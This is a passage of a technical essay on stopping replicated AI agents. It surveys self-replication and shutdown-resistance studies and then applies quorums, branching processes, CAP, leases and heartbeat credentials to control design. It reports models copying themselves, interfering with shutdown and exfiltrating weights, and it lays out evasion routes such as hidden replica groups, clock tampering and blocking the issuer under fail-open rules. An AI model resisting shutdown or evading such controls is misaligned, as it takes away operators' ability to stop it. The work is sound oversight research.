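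The newest results concern much cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), by two Anthropic researchers, reports that a model with 9 billion parameters set up a working model on 8 of 9 types of device. In another test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had to spread a small model across eight emulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), seven in the fifth. The same article reports that the success rate of installations rose from 45% to as much as 84% when each generation passed its debugging notes to the next.

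The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) sets out the limits of this test. The emulated devices accepted connections without a login, so the results are an upper bound. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication. He has a point about the eight-device test, since GLM-5.2 was spreading a different model, and switching off its one server would have ended the spread. Zhou and Freeman's warning concerns future small models, which they expect to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. A small model could run on the devices themselves, which would leave no central point to shut off, though the number of copies might take days to double.

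Only a year earlier, most of the evidence was about separate skills. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested the components of replication, such as obtaining weights, paying for computers and keeping copies running. In 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, the best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Every model failed the identity check, which was like those banks use. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole process but gave the agents access to the destination machine. Of the 32 systems tested, with ten trials each, 11 copied themselves.

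*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, still rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative. On this question it considers only those two 2025 studies, so the Palisade and worm experiments make part of its verdict out of date. Another part still holds, because no agent in any of these experiments had to find its own resources and keep its copies running for a long time while people tried to remove them.

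### Whether agents make copies unprompted

All the agents above were instructed to replicate or had a harness built for replication. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models jobs in which copying was one possible solution. The agents ran on a cluster, a set of machines whose management software starts and counts the copies of each program. Each model had ten trials per job.

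In one job, heavy demand was slowing down the agent's service, and the agent had to restore its performance. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in every trial, adding two replicas on average and never more than the job needed. Qwen2.5-72B added 6.6 on average and made too many in every trial. In the other job, an automatic process kept removing the agent's replicas to save resources, while under its instructions the agent's "primary mission" was to keep the service continuously available. The table shows how often six of the models made more replicas than necessary.

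| Model | Under heavy demand | While an automatic process removed replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

The two Claude models, which had been the most restrained, became two of the three that made the most copies. An agent told to keep a service available was following its instructions when it made copies, so it would be a stretch to call this a survival instinct. But many real agents will have similar instructions. Such an agent treats a removal as a fault to repair, as the recovery service did with A's disappearance at 12:08.

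Most of these replicas would be easy to find, because the agents made them through the cluster's own management software. But in 70% of its trials in the second job, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a new group of replicas outside the one under threat, and an operator who stopped the original group by name would have missed the new one.

Prohibiting the behavior worked on some models but not others. When the instructions for the first job also forbade the agent to use cluster resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies and o4-mini's rate of copying fell from 90% to 20%, but Qwen3-32B still copied itself in 90% of trials. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models complied perfectly, but their figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every trial, the same rate as before the ban. When the instructions added that failure would lead to shutdown, o4-mini's rate rose to 30%. They conclude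 from this that survival pressure can override a constraint, but the rise amounts to one extra run in ten trials.

The results of shutdown-resistance tests also depend on the set-up, and some set-ups produce far higher figures than the low failure rates that Biyani and colleagues measured. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even after an explicit instruction to leave it alone. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials after training on documents about its coming retraining for harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without those documents. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute, which reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to late 2025.

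Most agents will therefore probably not copy themselves in response to a stop. Whether an agent does depends on its instructions and model. A thousand replicas of one agent share both, so if one copies itself, the others are likely to do so too.

### Replicas that need a majority

Engineers have run replicated programs for decades, usually so that a service survives crashes. In a *replicated state machine*, several machines start from the same state and apply the same commands in the same order, so they all arrive at the same state. They keep the commands in a shared log. A command takes effect only after a required number of replicas, called a *quorum*, have recorded it.

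With n = 2f + 1 replicas, the usual quorum is a majority, f + 1. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one replica, and the protocol uses this overlap to ensure that the group never chooses two different commands for the same position in the log. The group can keep working after losing f replicas.

If it loses one more, it halts. The f replicas that remain are one short of a majority and can add nothing to the log. For n = 5, f is 2 and the quorum is 3, so a stop that disables any three replicas halts the group. Five independent copies have no quorum, and a stop has to disable every one of them. Suppose that each attempt to disable a replica succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others:

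- The majority group halts if at least three attempts succeed. The probability is 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991.
- The independent copies all stop only if five attempts succeed. The probability is 0.9⁵ = 0.590.

For an agent, the shared log must include the model's replies, as a message log does. One replica gets a reply, a majority of replicas record it, and then every replica applies it.

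Consistent replicas share a single history, so one approval leads to one payment, whichever replica makes it. The group can act only while a majority of its members are running and in contact, so during a partition at most one side can continue. Copies that diverge no longer share a single history, and each can act on its own. Khan's sixteen LangGraph processes, which turned one approval into sixteen effects, behaved like diverging copies, and stopping fifteen of them would have left one still able to act. An agent that keeps its replicas consistent is easier to halt and less likely to pay a bill twice, because no replica can act without a majority.

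Groups that also tolerate replicas that send false messages are even easier to halt. They typically need 3f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty ones, with a quorum of 2f + 1. A group of seven therefore has a quorum of five, so disabling three replicas halts it.

However, the two surviving replicas out of five are still running after the group halts, and the halt keeps them from acting only if every action with an outside effect requires the group's agreement. A replica with its own credential for the payment service could pay without that agreement. An agent that resists a stop could also abandon the protocol and continue as independent copies, unless the services it uses require proof that a majority agreed.

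The operator also has to disable replicas quickly, because a surviving majority can vote in replacements for lost members. An operator who disables one replica an hour may never disable a majority. Once the majority is gone, the survivors cannot vote, but some systems let an administrator restart the group from a single survivor, so the operator has to deny the agent access to that override.

Replicas can also depend on one another, or on something they share, without any voting.

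| How five replicas are connected | What a stop must disable |
|---|---|
| They form a majority group | Any three replicas |
| Each has its own weights and acts alone | All five replicas |
| All use the same provider's model | That provider's service to them |
| Two have weights and the other three send them their questions | The two replicas with weights |

Pan and colleagues tested mainly open-weight models because of the third arrangement. They point out that if OpenAI shut down the server behind a closed model, an agent using that model would stop, along with all its copies. The worm that Guan and colleagues built used the fourth arrangement, with copies on weak machines relying on copies that had a GPU. Disabling the GPU machines would leave the other copies unable to reason, at least until they reached a new machine with a GPU.

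In the running example, none of the four agents waits for another's agreement, so D could keep working after A, B and C were stopped. If all four use the same company's model, that company could end all their reasoning at once.

### The odds of reaching every copy

The earlier example of a thousand copies follows a general rule for replicas that act alone. If a stop reaches each replica with probability p, independently of the rest, it reaches all n of them with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.99:

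| Replicas | Chance that all stop | Average number left running |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 5 |

For a 99% chance of stopping all 500 copies, each attempt to stop a copy would have to succeed about 99.998% of the time. No ordinary operation on 500 machines in different places is that reliable, so operators repeat the attempt. If the rounds were independent, two would raise the chance of stopping all 500 to 95%, and three to 99.95%.

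Repeating a stop command can reach replicas that were missed because a message got lost or a machine was briefly overloaded, but not replicas that are missing from the operator's list or whose host refuses to cooperate. If each replica has an independent 1% chance of being unlisted or on an uncooperative host, the chance of stopping all 500 stays at 0.007 however often the operator tries. Above a few dozen replicas, a complete list therefore matters more than a more reliable stop command.

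Shared faults change these odds. Suppose a stop command either works on every replica, with probability 0.99, or fails on every replica because of a shared fault. The average number of survivors among 500 is still five, but there is now a 99% chance that none survive and a 1% chance that all do. An operator who tests the stop on one replica learns a lot about shared faults but almost nothing about faults specific to other replicas. A second stop mechanism that shares no components with the first protects against every replica surviving.

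### Copies that multiply during a stop

So far we have assumed a fixed number of replicas. If survivors can replicate, a stop becomes a race between removal and replication. The simplest mathematical model of this race is a *birth–death process*, in which each replica produces new ones at rate λ (lambda) and is removed at rate μ (mu), independently of the others. A rate of one third per hour means one event every three hours on average.

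Let q be the probability that a single replica and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next thing to happen to the replica is either a removal, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or a copying, with probability λ/(λ + μ). After a removal the line has ended. After a copying there are two replicas, and both lines have to end, which has probability q². So

q = μ/(λ + μ) + q² × λ/(λ + μ).

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = μ/λ, and the extinction probability is the smaller one. If μ ≥ λ, extinction is certain. If μ < λ, each replica's line dies out with probability μ/λ, and the lines of n starting replicas all die out with probability (μ/λ)ⁿ.

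The Palisade results give a plausible value for the replication rate λ under laboratory conditions. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its attempts, so at one attempt an hour it would make a new replica every three hours on average. How quickly defenders must remove replicas depends on this rate.

| Average time until removal | μ/λ | Chance that 1 replica's line ends | Chance that 10 replicas' lines all end |
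|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 hours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 10 days | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | Effectively 0 |

The last row uses ten days, which Air and colleagues cite as the median time companies take to detect an intrusion. If the operator removes replicas after six hours on average, their expected number doubles about every four hours. The agent is certain to disappear eventually if the average is under three hours, and no amount of effort on the first day makes up for a slower average. For example, if an operator stops 99% of 500 replicas in one sweep and then removes survivors and their copies after six hours on average, the agent has about an 8% chance of eventually disappearing.

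Even when extinction is certain, there is no guaranteed time by which it will happen. If defenders start with 50 replicas and remove each after two hours on average, they have a 73% chance of eliminating them all within 24 hours and a 99.4% chance within 48. When μ and λ are exactly equal, extinction is still certain, but the average time it takes is infinite. "All copies will eventually be gone" is a liveness property like those discussed earlier, and an operator who needs a deadline has to raise μ well above λ.

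Real replicas break most of the model's assumptions:

- *The supply of machines is limited.* Copying slows as suitable targets run out, which caps the number of replicas but removes none of them.
- *A new replica needs time before it can copy itself.* The exact formulas change, but a more general rule survives. Extinction is certain if the average replica makes fewer than one copy before its removal.
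- *Rates change for many replicas at once.* Repairing a widely shared flaw lowers λ everywhere, and withdrawing a shared credential can disable hundreds of replicas in a moment. In the other direction, λ can rise from one generation to the next, as it might with the debugging notes in the Android tests.
- *Some replicas are much harder to remove than others.* If nine in ten run on well-watched machines and the tenth sits on a forgotten server, a good average removal time hides the line that will survive.
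- *Zero may not be final.* In the model, an extinct population stays extinct, but one checkpoint and someone to load it can start the process again.

### What worms have taught defenders about speed

Network engineers have had to contain self-copying software before. In 2001 the Code Red worm infected some 360,000 computers in less than a day. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon, Voelker and Savage simulated its spread to find out how quickly defenders would have had to react to keep infections under 1% of vulnerable machines. They compared *address blacklisting*, which blocks traffic from machines known to be infected, with *content filtering*, which blocks traffic that matches the worm's pattern from any machine. Blacklisting had to take effect within 20 minutes of each infection, while filtering could start about two hours after the outbreak began. Both figures assumed that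 the defences covered the whole internet.

A blacklist falls behind with every new infection because somebody has to discover and add each machine. A filter needs only one discovery, and then it also works against copies that nobody has found. Stopping agent replicas one by one has the same weakness as the blacklist. A rule that payment services, cloud providers and others apply to every request made under the agent's authority is closer to the filter, because it doesn't depend on a complete list of replicas. But like the filter, it needs wide coverage. Moore and colleagues concluded that containment had to block nearly all paths across the internet, and one service that ignores the rule leaves an opening for every copy.

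The Code Red worm used a single attack, so one pattern could identify it and one patch could fix the flaw it exploited. The worm that Guan and colleagues built devised a separate attack for each machine, which makes filters on the attack much less useful. But agents that carry their own weights are large and spread slowly. Code Red could infect a machine in seconds, while the Palisade agents needed at least half an hour, even with a vulnerable target already identified.

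## Stop messages, and permission to run that expires

An agent can run until somebody tells it to stop, or only while somebody keeps renewing its permission. The two designs behave alike on a working network, but if messages stop arriving, the first agent keeps running and the second halts when its permission expires. In the running example, agent C receives no messages from 02:00 to 04:00.

Stop messages are simpler than expiring permission to run, and faster when they get through. Three impossibility theorems limit what an operator can expect of stop messages, but none proves that agents cannot be shut down.

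### Two generals and one stop order

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses an old puzzle, the *coordinated attack* problem. Two generals are camped on opposite hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks, so neither will attack unless sure the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger.

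No plan can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plans could, and take the one that needs the fewest delivered messages. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would therefore work without the last message, which contradicts the choice of plan. A plan with no messages fails because the second general never hears of the attack.

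The generals' problem is hard because a general who attacks alone will lose, but an agent that stops alone usually does no harm. A can stop even if C keeps running, and C can stop as soon as the order arrives, without knowing whether its acknowledgement will reach the operator. If the acknowledgement arrives, the operator knows that C received the order, and neither needs to send another message.

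In some handovers, a gap or an overlap does cause harm. Suppose C controls the cooling in the customer's machine room, and the operator wants a replacement to take over exactly when C stops. No exchange of messages over a lossy link can guarantee that. Depending on which error is worse, the operator has to either wait for C's confirmation and risk a gap, or start the replacement without it and risk an overlap. Halpern and Moses show that many practical systems can achieve weaker kinds of coordination, such as both parties acting within a fixed interval of each other.

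Repeating the order makes up for occasional lost messages but not for a partition. If an operator sent C the order every second from 02:00 to 04:00, all 7,200 attempts would fail.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, estimates that a fast agent could make about 6,000 unauthorised calls to other services if withdrawing its access is delayed by sixty seconds. At the same rate, it could make 720,000 in two hours.

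### A dead machine and a slow one

At 02:01 the operator might want the surviving machines to agree on whether C has stopped. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) is about this kind of agreement. Each machine starts with a vote of 0 or 1. All machines that decide must decide the same way, and both outcomes must be possible. The network eventually delivers every message, but messages and computations can take any length of time, the machines have no synchronised clocks, and one machine may die without warning. The paper proves that every protocol for this task has some run in which no machine ever decides.

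The proof has two parts:

1. *Some starting votes leave the outcome open.* Suppose instead that every set of votes fixed the outcome in advance. Change one set into another a single vote at a time, and somewhere two sets that differ only in one machine's vote must lead to different outcomes. Now let that machine be dead from the start. The others receive exactly the same messages in both cases, so they must reach the same decision, which is a contradiction.
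2. *The outcome can stay open for ever.* Take any state in which both outcomes are possible, and any message waiting for delivery. There is always an order of events that delivers this message and still leaves both outcomes possible. If there were not, a single step by one machine would have to settle the matter. That machine could fall silent at just that point, and the others would have to decide without knowing whether it had taken the step.

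No machine fails in the run that the proof constructs. The possibility of a failure is enough, because a machine waiting for another that has gone silent may wait forever, but if it stops waiting, it may wrongly treat the other machine as failed.

Fischer and colleagues exclude protocols that always give the same answer, since those reach agreement trivially. A stop order is close to this excluded case, because the operator has already made the decision and the agents only have to receive it, without reaching consensus. In the theorem's model every message arrives eventually, so a stop message would reach every working agent, though with no deadline. Fischer and colleagues also state that their result does not make agreement unsolvable in practice, and call for models with realistic assumptions about timing.

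Those assumptions make silence evidence of a crash. If no message ever takes more than two seconds and C always answers within five, nine seconds of silence after a query proves that C has crashed. A partition breaks the first assumption, and the silence then shows only that either C or the link has failed. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) describes how later researchers packaged such assumptions as a *failure detector*, a component that tells each machine which others it should suspect of having crashed. Detectors used in practice can be wrong for a while. One useful kind, the *eventually perfect* detector, sooner or later suspects every crashed machine permanently and stops suspecting any that are working.

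Falsely suspecting that an agent has crashed is harmful. If a recovery service wrongly concludes at 02:01 that C has crashed and restores it elsewhere, two copies of C are running. If the operator makes the same mistake, they write in the incident report that C has stopped while C is still changing files on the customer's server.

### A stop record on both sides of a partition

An operator could instead keep a record of which agents may run, and have every agent read it before acting. To survive failures, the record needs copies in several places, including one near C. The *CAP theorem* limits such a record, because no service can have all three of consistency (every reader sees the latest value), availability (every request gets an answer) and partition tolerance. Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved the theorem in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant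 Web Services*.

In the example, the operator writes "stopped" at 02:00 on one side of the break, and C reads the copy on the other side at 02:05. No message has crossed, so the copy near C is in the same state as if nobody had written anything. If it answers, it must say "may run", which is out of date, so it can avoid a wrong answer only by not answering. Giving every machine a timer does not help, because C's side still looks the same whether or not the operator has written "stopped".

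The theorem leaves the operator free to choose which property to give up. Gilbert and Lynch point out that a service that ignores all requests is consistent, and *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) describes the more useful version, in which requests may have to wait until the partition heals. If C must have an answer before it acts, it does nothing without one, and the stop holds. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, base their protocol on this choice. It denies or holds back requests that it cannot check against current records, so its safety does not depend on any message arriving by a deadline. The drawback is that agents nobody has stopped must also wait.

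Reading a distant record before every action would be slow even when nothing has failed. Engineers who had the same problem with shared files in the 1980s found a compromise.

### How a lease works

A *lease* is permission that lapses at a set time unless somebody renews it. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) designed it for workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. A workstation with a ten-second lease on a file can read its own copy for that long without contacting the server. Before changing the file, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one does not reply, the server waits for that lease to run out and then makes the change. While a change is waiting, the server grants no new leases on the file, since otherwise the wait might never end.

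For an agent, the stop order takes the place of the change to the file. An *issuer* grants the leases, and a *supervisor*, a small program on the agent's machine but outside the agent, enforces them:

1. The supervisor asks the issuer for a lease.
2. The issuer checks its durable record. If it finds no stop order, it grants a lease with an expiry time.
3. The supervisor lets the agent work until then, and asks for a renewal well before the lease runs out.
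4. When the operator gives a stop order, the issuer first records it and from then on refuses all renewals. It also sends stop messages, which will halt the reachable agents early.
5. If the supervisor has no valid lease at the expiry time, it ends the agent's process.
6. Once the last lease has run out, with a margin for errors, the issuer can treat the agent as halted, even if it has heard nothing.

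Once a lease expires, the operator can conclude that the agent has stopped without hearing from it, which no stop message allows. Gray and Cheriton describe leases as a way to "draw conclusions after a passage of time, possibly in the absence of communication". The CAP theorem still applies, so a stop order can take up to one lease term to take effect, and after that, agents cut off from the operator become unavailable.

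### From the last renewal to the halt

Let L be the length of the lease, ε (epsilon) the most by which the supervisor's clock can lag behind the issuer's, and *a* the longest time that an action can take. Suppose the issuer renews the lease at time t, so it expires at t + L. A supervisor with a lagging clock reads that time up to ε late. Just before that, the agent may have begun an action that lasts *a*. So the longest time from the last renewal to the halt is

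T = L + ε + a.

With a lease of 15 minutes, clocks that agree to within a second and test runs of up to four minutes, T is 19 minutes and 1 second. Almost all of the time beyond the lease comes from the test runs, and the supervisor can remove it by refusing to start any action that might not finish before the lease expires. To be sure of halting by t + L, the supervisor has to treat the lease as lasting only L − ε − a. Gray and Cheriton similarly shorten the lease at the holder's end, by subtracting the clock error and the time that the grant takes to arrive. The supervisor can also end a running action by force, but that doesn't recall a payment request that has already reached the bank.

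The clocks need not agree on the time of day if the issuer gives the lease a duration instead of an expiry time. They must still run at nearly the same speed, and the supervisor must count from when it requested the lease, because counting from when the reply arrived would add the network delay. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by about 20 parts in a million, or 0.018 seconds in 15 minutes. Clock faults are dangerous when the supervisor's clock runs slow or the issuer's runs fast, because the agent may still be working when the issuer treats it as halted. The reverse faults only make agents halt or renew too early.

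In the running example, C's 15-minute credentials are already leases on its permission to act. Suppose its supervisor also enforces a 15-minute lease on running, and C last renewed just before 02:00. If the supervisor starts nothing that might outlast the lease, C halts by about 02:15. With stop messages alone, even a perfectly obedient C would keep working until the link came back at 04:00. The supervisor will request a renewal once the link is back, so the stop order must still be on record then.

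### Leases handed down a chain

A started B, and B started D. In a simple design, each agent renews the leases of the agents it started, for 15 minutes at a time. If the issuer renews A's lease for the last time at 02:00 and no stop message reaches A, B or D, A can run until 02:15. Just before it halts, A can renew B's lease until 02:30, and just before that lease ends, B can renew D's until 02:45. The chain can therefore take 45 minutes to lapse, and each further generation would add another 15.

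The fix is a rule that no child's lease may outlast its parent's. D's lease then ends no later than B's, and B's no later than A's, so all three end by 02:15, however long a lease D requests.

| Agent | Latest halt with independent leases | Latest halt if no lease outlasts the parent's |
|---|---|---|
| A | 02:15 | 02:15 |
| B | 02:30 | 02:15 |
| C (cut off from A) | 02:15 | 02:15 |
| D | 02:45 | 02:15 |

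With independent leases, C halts half an hour before D, because the partition that stops anyone from reaching C also cuts it off from the parent that would have renewed its lease. But if C had started a helper on the customer's server, C could have kept that helper running until 02:30. Killing A's process at 02:01 would bring D's limit forward to about 02:31, which is still twice as long as under the rule.

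The times in the table leave out clock errors and actions in progress. If every lease has an absolute expiry time, each agent's clock error counts only once, however long the chain. If the agents pass on durations instead, the errors add up from one generation to the next. The rule also means that if A is late in renewing its own lease, all the agents below it have less time left on theirs.

For many current credentials, expiry is the only way to make the operator's decision take effect all the way down a chain of delegation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation largely unsolved for tokens that agents can pass on without contacting a central server, because there is no clear way to withdraw them immediately once they have been passed on. It suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the time. At Parakhin's rate of 100 calls a second, a 15-minute lease allows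 90,000 calls unless it also sets a lower limit, such as 200. A single trusted counter has to track calls across all copies of the agent, or each copy will start again from zero.

### Heartbeats that credentials depend on

An expiry of 15 minutes is slow by software standards. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, brings the limit down to 40 seconds and moves the check from the agent's machine to the services it uses. The parent agent signs a short numbered message, the *heartbeat*, every ten seconds and sends it to its children. Whenever a child calls a service, it must present its own credential, the latest heartbeat and a signature over a fresh random number chosen by the service. The service checks four things:

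- The heartbeat is no more than three numbers old by the service's own clock.
- The parent's key signed it.
- The child's credential belongs to that parent.
- The child's own key signed the request.

The service does all this with a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it needs no connection to the parent or to any central server. If the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats end. Each heartbeat covers ten seconds, and services accept number 100 until number 104 begins, so it is useful for at most 40 seconds plus any clock error. In Deochake's test with these settings, the last accepted request came after 39.2 seconds.

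Other tests used language-model agents (GPT-4o-mini) and settings with a limit of 20 seconds. After Deochake killed the parent of five workers, the workers made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds of the test and could have continued for the rest of the hour. In a hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels, killing the top agent locked out the other 48 within 16 seconds, and locking out the lowest level took no longer than locking out the highest. When Deochake planted an instruction to ignore authentication errors, the worker kept trying, but the service refused all ten of its calls.

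The checks add little overhead. A complete authentication took 0.26 milliseconds in the faster of two implementations, and the whole scheme added 0.71% to the time agents needed for five programming tasks. Heartbeats for a thousand agents use about 17 kilobytes a second. The claimed ninety-fold improvement compares 40 seconds with a token that lasts an hour. Against the 15-minute credentials in the running example, the improvement is about 22-fold, which is still large. Nearly all the measurements come from one workstation, and Deochake has not tested distributing heartbeats across real data centres.

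The limit holds only under certain assumptions:

- *Services have accurate clocks.* With a service's clock 30 seconds slow, the window grew to 70 seconds. A fast clock causes wrongful refusals instead.
- *The parent's signing key stays secret.* Anyone who steals it can produce heartbeats indefinitely. Deochake therefore keeps it in secure hardware, and admits that replacing a stolen key requires a working network.
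- *The service stored the parent's public key before the partition.* Otherwise it refuses everyone.
- *The parent stays stopped.* If a recovery service restores A and the copy can use the same signing key, the heartbeats resume and every descendant's credential works again.

Deochake also proposes stopping a single child by having the parent send heartbeats only to the other children. But all children of a parent use the same heartbeat, so the excluded child could keep running if a sibling forwarded it one. To stop a child that might get heartbeats this way, the operator has to stop the parent or revoke the child's credential in some other way.

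In the running example, if A sent the heartbeats and the operator stopped it at 02:00, services that check the heartbeats would refuse C from about 02:00:40. The customer's own server could be one of these services, despite the partition. C's process would keep running. The next section covers what such refusals can achieve on their own.

### What an outage costs

If the issuer fails, every lease eventually runs out and even legitimate agents halt. The length of the lease therefore determines both how long an agent can keep running after the issuer decides to stop it and how long an outage healthy agents can survive. For example, if each agent renews after a third of its lease, an agent still has two thirds of its lease left when an outage begins just before its renewal.

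| Lease | Renewal every | Latest halt after a stop order | Outage that every agent survives | Renewals per second for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 1,000 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 33 |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 40 minutes | 8 |
| 24 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours | 16 hours | 0.35 |

Short leases seldom cause too much traffic. Gray and Cheriton found that ten-second leases cut file-consistency traffic to a tenth of what it was when workstations checked with the server every time, and total server load was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. Outages are the harder problem. An issuer that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If that downtime came in five-minute outages, agents with 15-minute leases would keep running through all of them, while agents with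 30-second leases would halt each time. Halting can itself do damage, for example when an agent is halfway through moving a customer's records to a new database.

Occasional lost messages cause few wrongful stops. Deochake simulated a hundred agents on a network that lost one heartbeat in ten, and services refused 0.15% of legitimate requests, because an agent has to miss four heartbeats in a row before it is refused. Sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced this to 0.01%. Giving agents a few heartbeats in advance had the same effect, but it also lets them keep running for longer after a stop. These results assume independent losses. If the connection fails completely, a healthy group of agents freezes after 40 seconds, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work.

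Letting agents continue whenever the issuer is unreachable, which engineers call *failing open*, destroys the guarantee, because a network partition then has the same effect as a renewal. An agent that wanted to keep running would only have to block its own connection to the issuer.

A better way to reduce the disruption from outages is to give different kinds of work leases of different lengths. Gilbert and Lynch describe large systems whose parts each strike their own balance between consistency and availability. An agent that summarises public documents could have a lease of a day, while the right to make payments might last 30 seconds. During a short outage the agent would lose its riskiest abilities first and could carry on with the rest.

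### The design of the issuer

A single machine is too fragile to be the issuer, so an operator will want several, which brings back the problem of agreement. If stop orders and renewals both need a majority of the machines, any renewal after a stop order involves at least one machine that has the order, because majorities overlap. The group must also put stop orders and renewals in a single sequence, so that a renewal already under way cannot go through after a stop order.

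The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson and CAP theorems both apply to this group, so some runs may never reach a decision, and the smaller side of a partition cannot renew any leases. Both failures are safe here because leases expire unless the group decides to renew them. Such groups work well in practice. According to Gilbert and Lynch, agreement is possible if fewer than half the machines crash and the network eventually behaves predictably for long enough. They cite Google's Chubby, which other programs use to share locks and small files, as a successful system that puts consistency first and is then as available as conditions allow.

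Recording a stop and renewing a lease can require different numbers of machines, as long as the two numbers add up to more than the total. With five machines, an operator could require two for a stop and four for every renewal. The stop then works even if the operator can reach only two machines while the agents can reach all five. However, renewals can then tolerate the loss of only one machine, instead of the two they could lose if both requests required three.

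The issuer should renew a lease only when it finds a valid entry for the agent and no stop order. It should refuse if the agent is unknown, the record is damaged or an internal error occurs. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a strict version of these checks. Before issuing a short-lived token, a service verifies, among other things, that nobody has revoked the agent's credential, that the agent's mandate has not expired and allows the action, and that a person has approved the action where the rules require it. The service also checks a counter that must rise with every request. If the counter has not risen, the service treats the agent as a clone and revokes the credential.

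If the issuer crashes and restarts without a list of the leases it granted, it cannot determine when the last one will end. Gray and Cheriton's solution is for the issuer to store only the length of the longest lease it has ever granted, and to wait that long after a restart. With agents, the issuer can accept stop orders immediately, but it must wait out this period before treating any agent as halted.

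People also have to operate the issuer, and the rules for stopping and resuming should differ because a mistaken stop usually loses some work, while a mistaken resumption may allow an effect that nobody can undo. Suppose three people hold keys, each person can be reached within five minutes with probability 0.8, and each key has an independent 1% chance of being held by someone unauthorized.

| Rule | Chance that the right people can act within five minutes | Chance that an intruder could act |
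|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 89.6% | 0.03% |

The first rule suits stopping, where speed matters, and the second suits resuming. But letting any one person stop the agents exposes the operator to sabotage, since one stolen key can halt them all. The operator can limit the damage by requiring signed orders, logging them and making each key work on only some of the agents.

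The people who approve a resumption must also be independent. Zhu and Wang's protocol for self-modifying agents counts approvals by who ultimately controls the approving key, because an agent could otherwise set up several approvers under different names and certify itself. The protocol also requires a fresh grant from an authority that does not derive from the revoked one. Resuming under this rule leaves the old stop order in place, so leases and credentials from before the stop remain useless. To prevent the same kind of self-approval, no agent should have administrative access to the issuer, including the coding agents that maintain the operator's other systems.

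### When the agent controls the clock

A lease needs a clock to determine when it expires and a supervisor program to enforce it. If the agent can change either one, the lease can't guarantee that the agent will stop. An agent with administrator rights on its machine could set the clock back, remove the supervisor or start a copy of itself without one.

| Who checks the lease | What ends at expiry | What an agent needs in order to continue |
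|---|---|---|
| The agent's own harness | All its work | Control of its own program or clock |
| A supervisor on the host machine | The process on that machine | Administrator rights, or another machine |
| The company that runs the model | The agent's access to that model | Another model, or its own weights |
| The services that the agent uses | Effects on those services | Services that do not check |

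The check is further from the agent in each successive row. Deochake's heartbeats belong in the last row, so a child gains nothing by changing its own clock. An operator can combine checks from several rows, and the agent then has to get past each one.

An outside check works only where someone is willing to run it. B runs at a second provider and C on a customer's server, so the operator needs the owner's consent to install a supervisor on either machine. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) says that an operator can act unilaterally only up to this boundary between organisations.

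The hardest case is an agent with its own weights on a machine it controls. The open-weight agents that copied themselves in the Palisade experiments needed no model provider, and the machines they broke into would not have checked for a lease. A 15-minute lease would therefore not have stopped the copying, even though each replication took 30 to 60 minutes and the lease would have expired before the first new copy was ready. If C were such an agent and had taken over the customer's server, it could keep reasoning and copying itself after 02:15. Its expired lease would block its actions only at services that check the lease.

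## Blocking the actions of copies that keep running

A lease halts an agent only if a program on the agent's machine detects the expiry in time. The limit of L + ε + a also assumes that every action has a known maximum duration. Both conditions can fail on real machines, because a program may pause, or its message may be delayed in the network, for an unpredictable time. An operator who needs to rule out further effects therefore has to make the services that agents act on reject late requests.

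### A pause that outlasts the lease

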